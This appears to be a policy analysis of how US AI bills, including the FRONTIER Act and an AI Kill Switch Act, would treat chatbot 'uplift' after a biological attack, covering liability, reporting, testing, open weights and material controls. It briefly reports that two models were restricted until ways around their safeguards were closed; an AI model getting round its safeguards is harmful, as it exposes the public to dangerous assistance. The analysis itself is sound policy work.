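Under the FRONTIER Act, Crowell & Moring report, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would not have to prove that the model caused a past attack, but the danger would have to come from help that is not publicly available. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) says this power would apply to models that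 the government considers too dangerous. Crowell & Moring say it would apply to models that cause certain catastrophic incidents, in which case the developer could dispute causation.

The government has apparently imposed restrictions like these without a new law. Newsit, citing the Journal, reports that the Commerce Department temporarily restricted two Anthropic models until the company closed ways around their safeguards. The restrictions were based on a weakness in the product and did not require that anyone had been harmed.

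The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act could be stricter on open-weight models in practice. It would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, but a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. If the final text applied to open-weight releases, it could effectively ban them without mentioning uplift.

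Controls on materials and laboratories depend least on what a chatbot did. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. That rule would apply to a purchase whether the customer learned what to buy from a chatbot, a professor or a book.

| Rule | Current proposal | Trigger | Must someone show that the model made a difference? |
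|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | Florida's payments to victims; existing negligence law | Harm from a crime or from carelessness | Usually yes |
| Criminal liability for assisting | Florida's penalties | A product "participates in a crime" | Perhaps not, but knowledge or intent may be needed |
| Duty to report incidents | AI Incident Reporting Act; FRONTIER Act | A capability giving "uplift"; harm from non-public help | In part |
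| Duty to report users | Uthmeier's call for police alerts | What the user writes | No |
| Testing before release | Senate duty-of-care draft | A powerful model nearing release | No, though a pass mark may measure uplift |
| Limits on answers or customers | FRONTIER Act emergency orders | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Not for a past attack |
| Limits on open-weight release | FRONTIER Act assessments; AI Kill Switch Act | Publishing the weights; being unable to shut a model down | No, though a refusal might rest on uplift |
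| Controls on materials and laboratories | AI Action Plan | An order for genetic material | No |

### Three findings after an attempt

If investigators report that the attack clearly would not have succeeded without the model, every rule in the table becomes easier to satisfy. Victims have a strong argument on causation, and legislators can justify even burdensome restrictions on biological answers. Prosecutors still have to prove what the company knew.

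If investigators find no uplift, the claim that the chatbot's answers caused the injury fails. Restrictions on chatbot answers and open weights also lose much of their support, at least until someone shows that newer models are more helpful. A duty to report users survives, because a user who tells a chatbot about his plan has given a warning whether or not he learned anything. The case for controls on materials gets stronger, since the attacker evidently didn't need AI's help.

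The experts will probably disagree. The developer's log may be incomplete, investigators will not know everything the suspect had read, and the two sides will choose different baselines. Congress may also want answers before anyone can run a search-only comparison. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new AI caucus in the House plans to assess the causes of incidents quickly and advise Congress. However, the caucus would draw partly on its members' contacts in industry, and those companies may be the ones under suspicion.

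| Rule | Clear uplift | No uplift | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | Strong claim | Claim over the answers fails | Victims usually lose on causation |
| Criminal liability | Turns on knowledge or intent | Harder to bring before a jury | Turns on knowledge or intent |
| Reporting incidents | Duty applies | Developer may be exempt | Developer decides first |
| Reporting users | Useful | Useful | Useful |
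| Testing | Easy to justify | Less urgent | Attractive, because it could settle the question |
| Limits on answers or open weights | Easier to justify | Hard to justify | Bitterly contested |
| Controls on materials | Useful | Strongest case | Useful |

Courts and legislatures treat doubt differently. If jurors think there is a 40% chance that the attack needed the model, a court that requires proof that it "more likely than not" did will award nothing for the model's answers. A legislator who accepts the same 40% can still vote for a rule that imposes a modest burden. A developer that persuades everyone that nobody can know what its model added may therefore win the lawsuit but still face mandatory testing, because testing is the obvious way to reduce that uncertainty.

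Testing and reporting rules would be easier to pass, partly because their supporters have less to prove, but these rules aren't necessarily the best. A badly designed reporting duty could overwhelm the police with harmless conversations.

### How the event would change the result

A failed attempt with a toxin would suit the developer. Nobody is hurt, so there is little to sue over, and the FRONTIER Act's harm trigger does not apply. Ricin recipes were in mail-order pamphlets decades before ChatGPT, so the information was already available. Moran's near-miss clause might still require a report. The most likely political response would be hearings and a duty to report users, especially if the suspect had told the chatbot what he wanted the toxin for.

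If the attacker released a contagious pathogen, people would keep falling ill while experts argued over the model's contribution, and officials would be under pressure to restrict models within days. They could justify caution even at low uplift because the possible death toll is much larger. But they might restrict the wrong model, since it could take weeks to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, let alone which chatbot the attacker had used.

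A company that hosts its model can search conversations, report users and switch the model off. Most of the rules in the table assume the company can do these things. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on his own computer, a duty to report users would have achieved nothing, and an order to shut the model down would come too late. The remaining options for legislators would be testing before release, limits on future releases, and controls on materials.

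Florida could try to hold the open-weight developer responsible anyway. Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) says the proposal would cover any company with a say in the design, training, deployment or safety settings of a system available in the state. That seems to include a developer that trained the model and then gave it away, though a law that required knowledge would probably not cover it.

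### The case for acting elsewhere

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked on the 2024 marginal-risk paper, argue that if a lack of information is not what stops attackers, rules on models add little safety, and defenses should target later steps toward an attack. They have made a similar argument about phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a thief, but an email provider can block the message when it arrives.

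In biology, this means checking who buys materials, watching for outbreaks and preparing treatments. These measures work against attackers who never use AI and against those who switch to a downloaded model after a hosted one refuses them. They also leave students and vaccine researchers free to ask questions. The low completion rates in the largest laboratory trial give the argument some support.

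A hypothetical example shows how strong the argument is. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 4 in 1,000 without AI models and 5 in 1,000 with them. A rule on models that removes a fifth of the added risk prevents two expected deaths a year. A control on materials that stops a fifth of all attacks prevents ten. If both cost the same and the government can afford only one, it should choose the control on materials.

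But the government can often afford both. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the rule on models is worth having at any cost below $20 million a year. A requirement to keep logs or run a standard test might cost less than that. A rule that made chatbots refuse most questions about viruses would almost certainly cost more, counting the value of the lost answers. So low uplift is a good argument only against expensive rules.

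The calculation also shows why a legislator can act even when experts disagree. If half the experts think models add nothing, half think they add 2 in 1,000, and the legislator trusts both groups equally, his best estimate is still 1 in 1,000.

The critics' argument applies least well to reporting users to the police. A report can stop an attacker who would have succeeded without the chatbot, so it can remove more risk than the chatbot added. But the value of reporting depends on dangerous people continuing to confide in chatbots, and they may stop once it's widely known that the companies report them.

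### Who could pass a law in 2027

President Trump has resisted binding rules on AI developers. In September he said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a new regulatory bill. His administration had also opposed a Utah Republican's bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. In a letter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate.

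On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that broke it after an attack would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty under the accord. On the same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might fail to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

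Some Republicans also support binding rules. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, took part in the Senate negotiations. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. In November Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

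The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Passing most laws takes 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House if everyone votes. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of their views on biological weapons.

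A failed attempt would most plausibly lead to hearings, more state bills and a federal reporting proposal that Trump could still block. After the release of a contagious agent that killed hundreds, a binding federal law within a year seems more likely than not, because Republicans would find it hard to defend a voluntary accord to frightened voters. Both forecasts are judgments, and the details of the attack could change them. For example, if investigators found that the attacker had used a Chinese open-weight model, Congress could turn to trade restrictions instead.

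Any federal law could also override state rules. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one national standard that companies can follow everywhere, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

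The bill matters for the already-online defense because its definition of catastrophic risk includes the words "not publicly available". If Congress quickly passed the July text after an attack, a state might be unable to require reports of every mass-casualty attack involving a chatbot, regardless of whether the information was already public. Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only weaker state laws and would expand incident reporting. The reported changes do not include removing "not publicly available".
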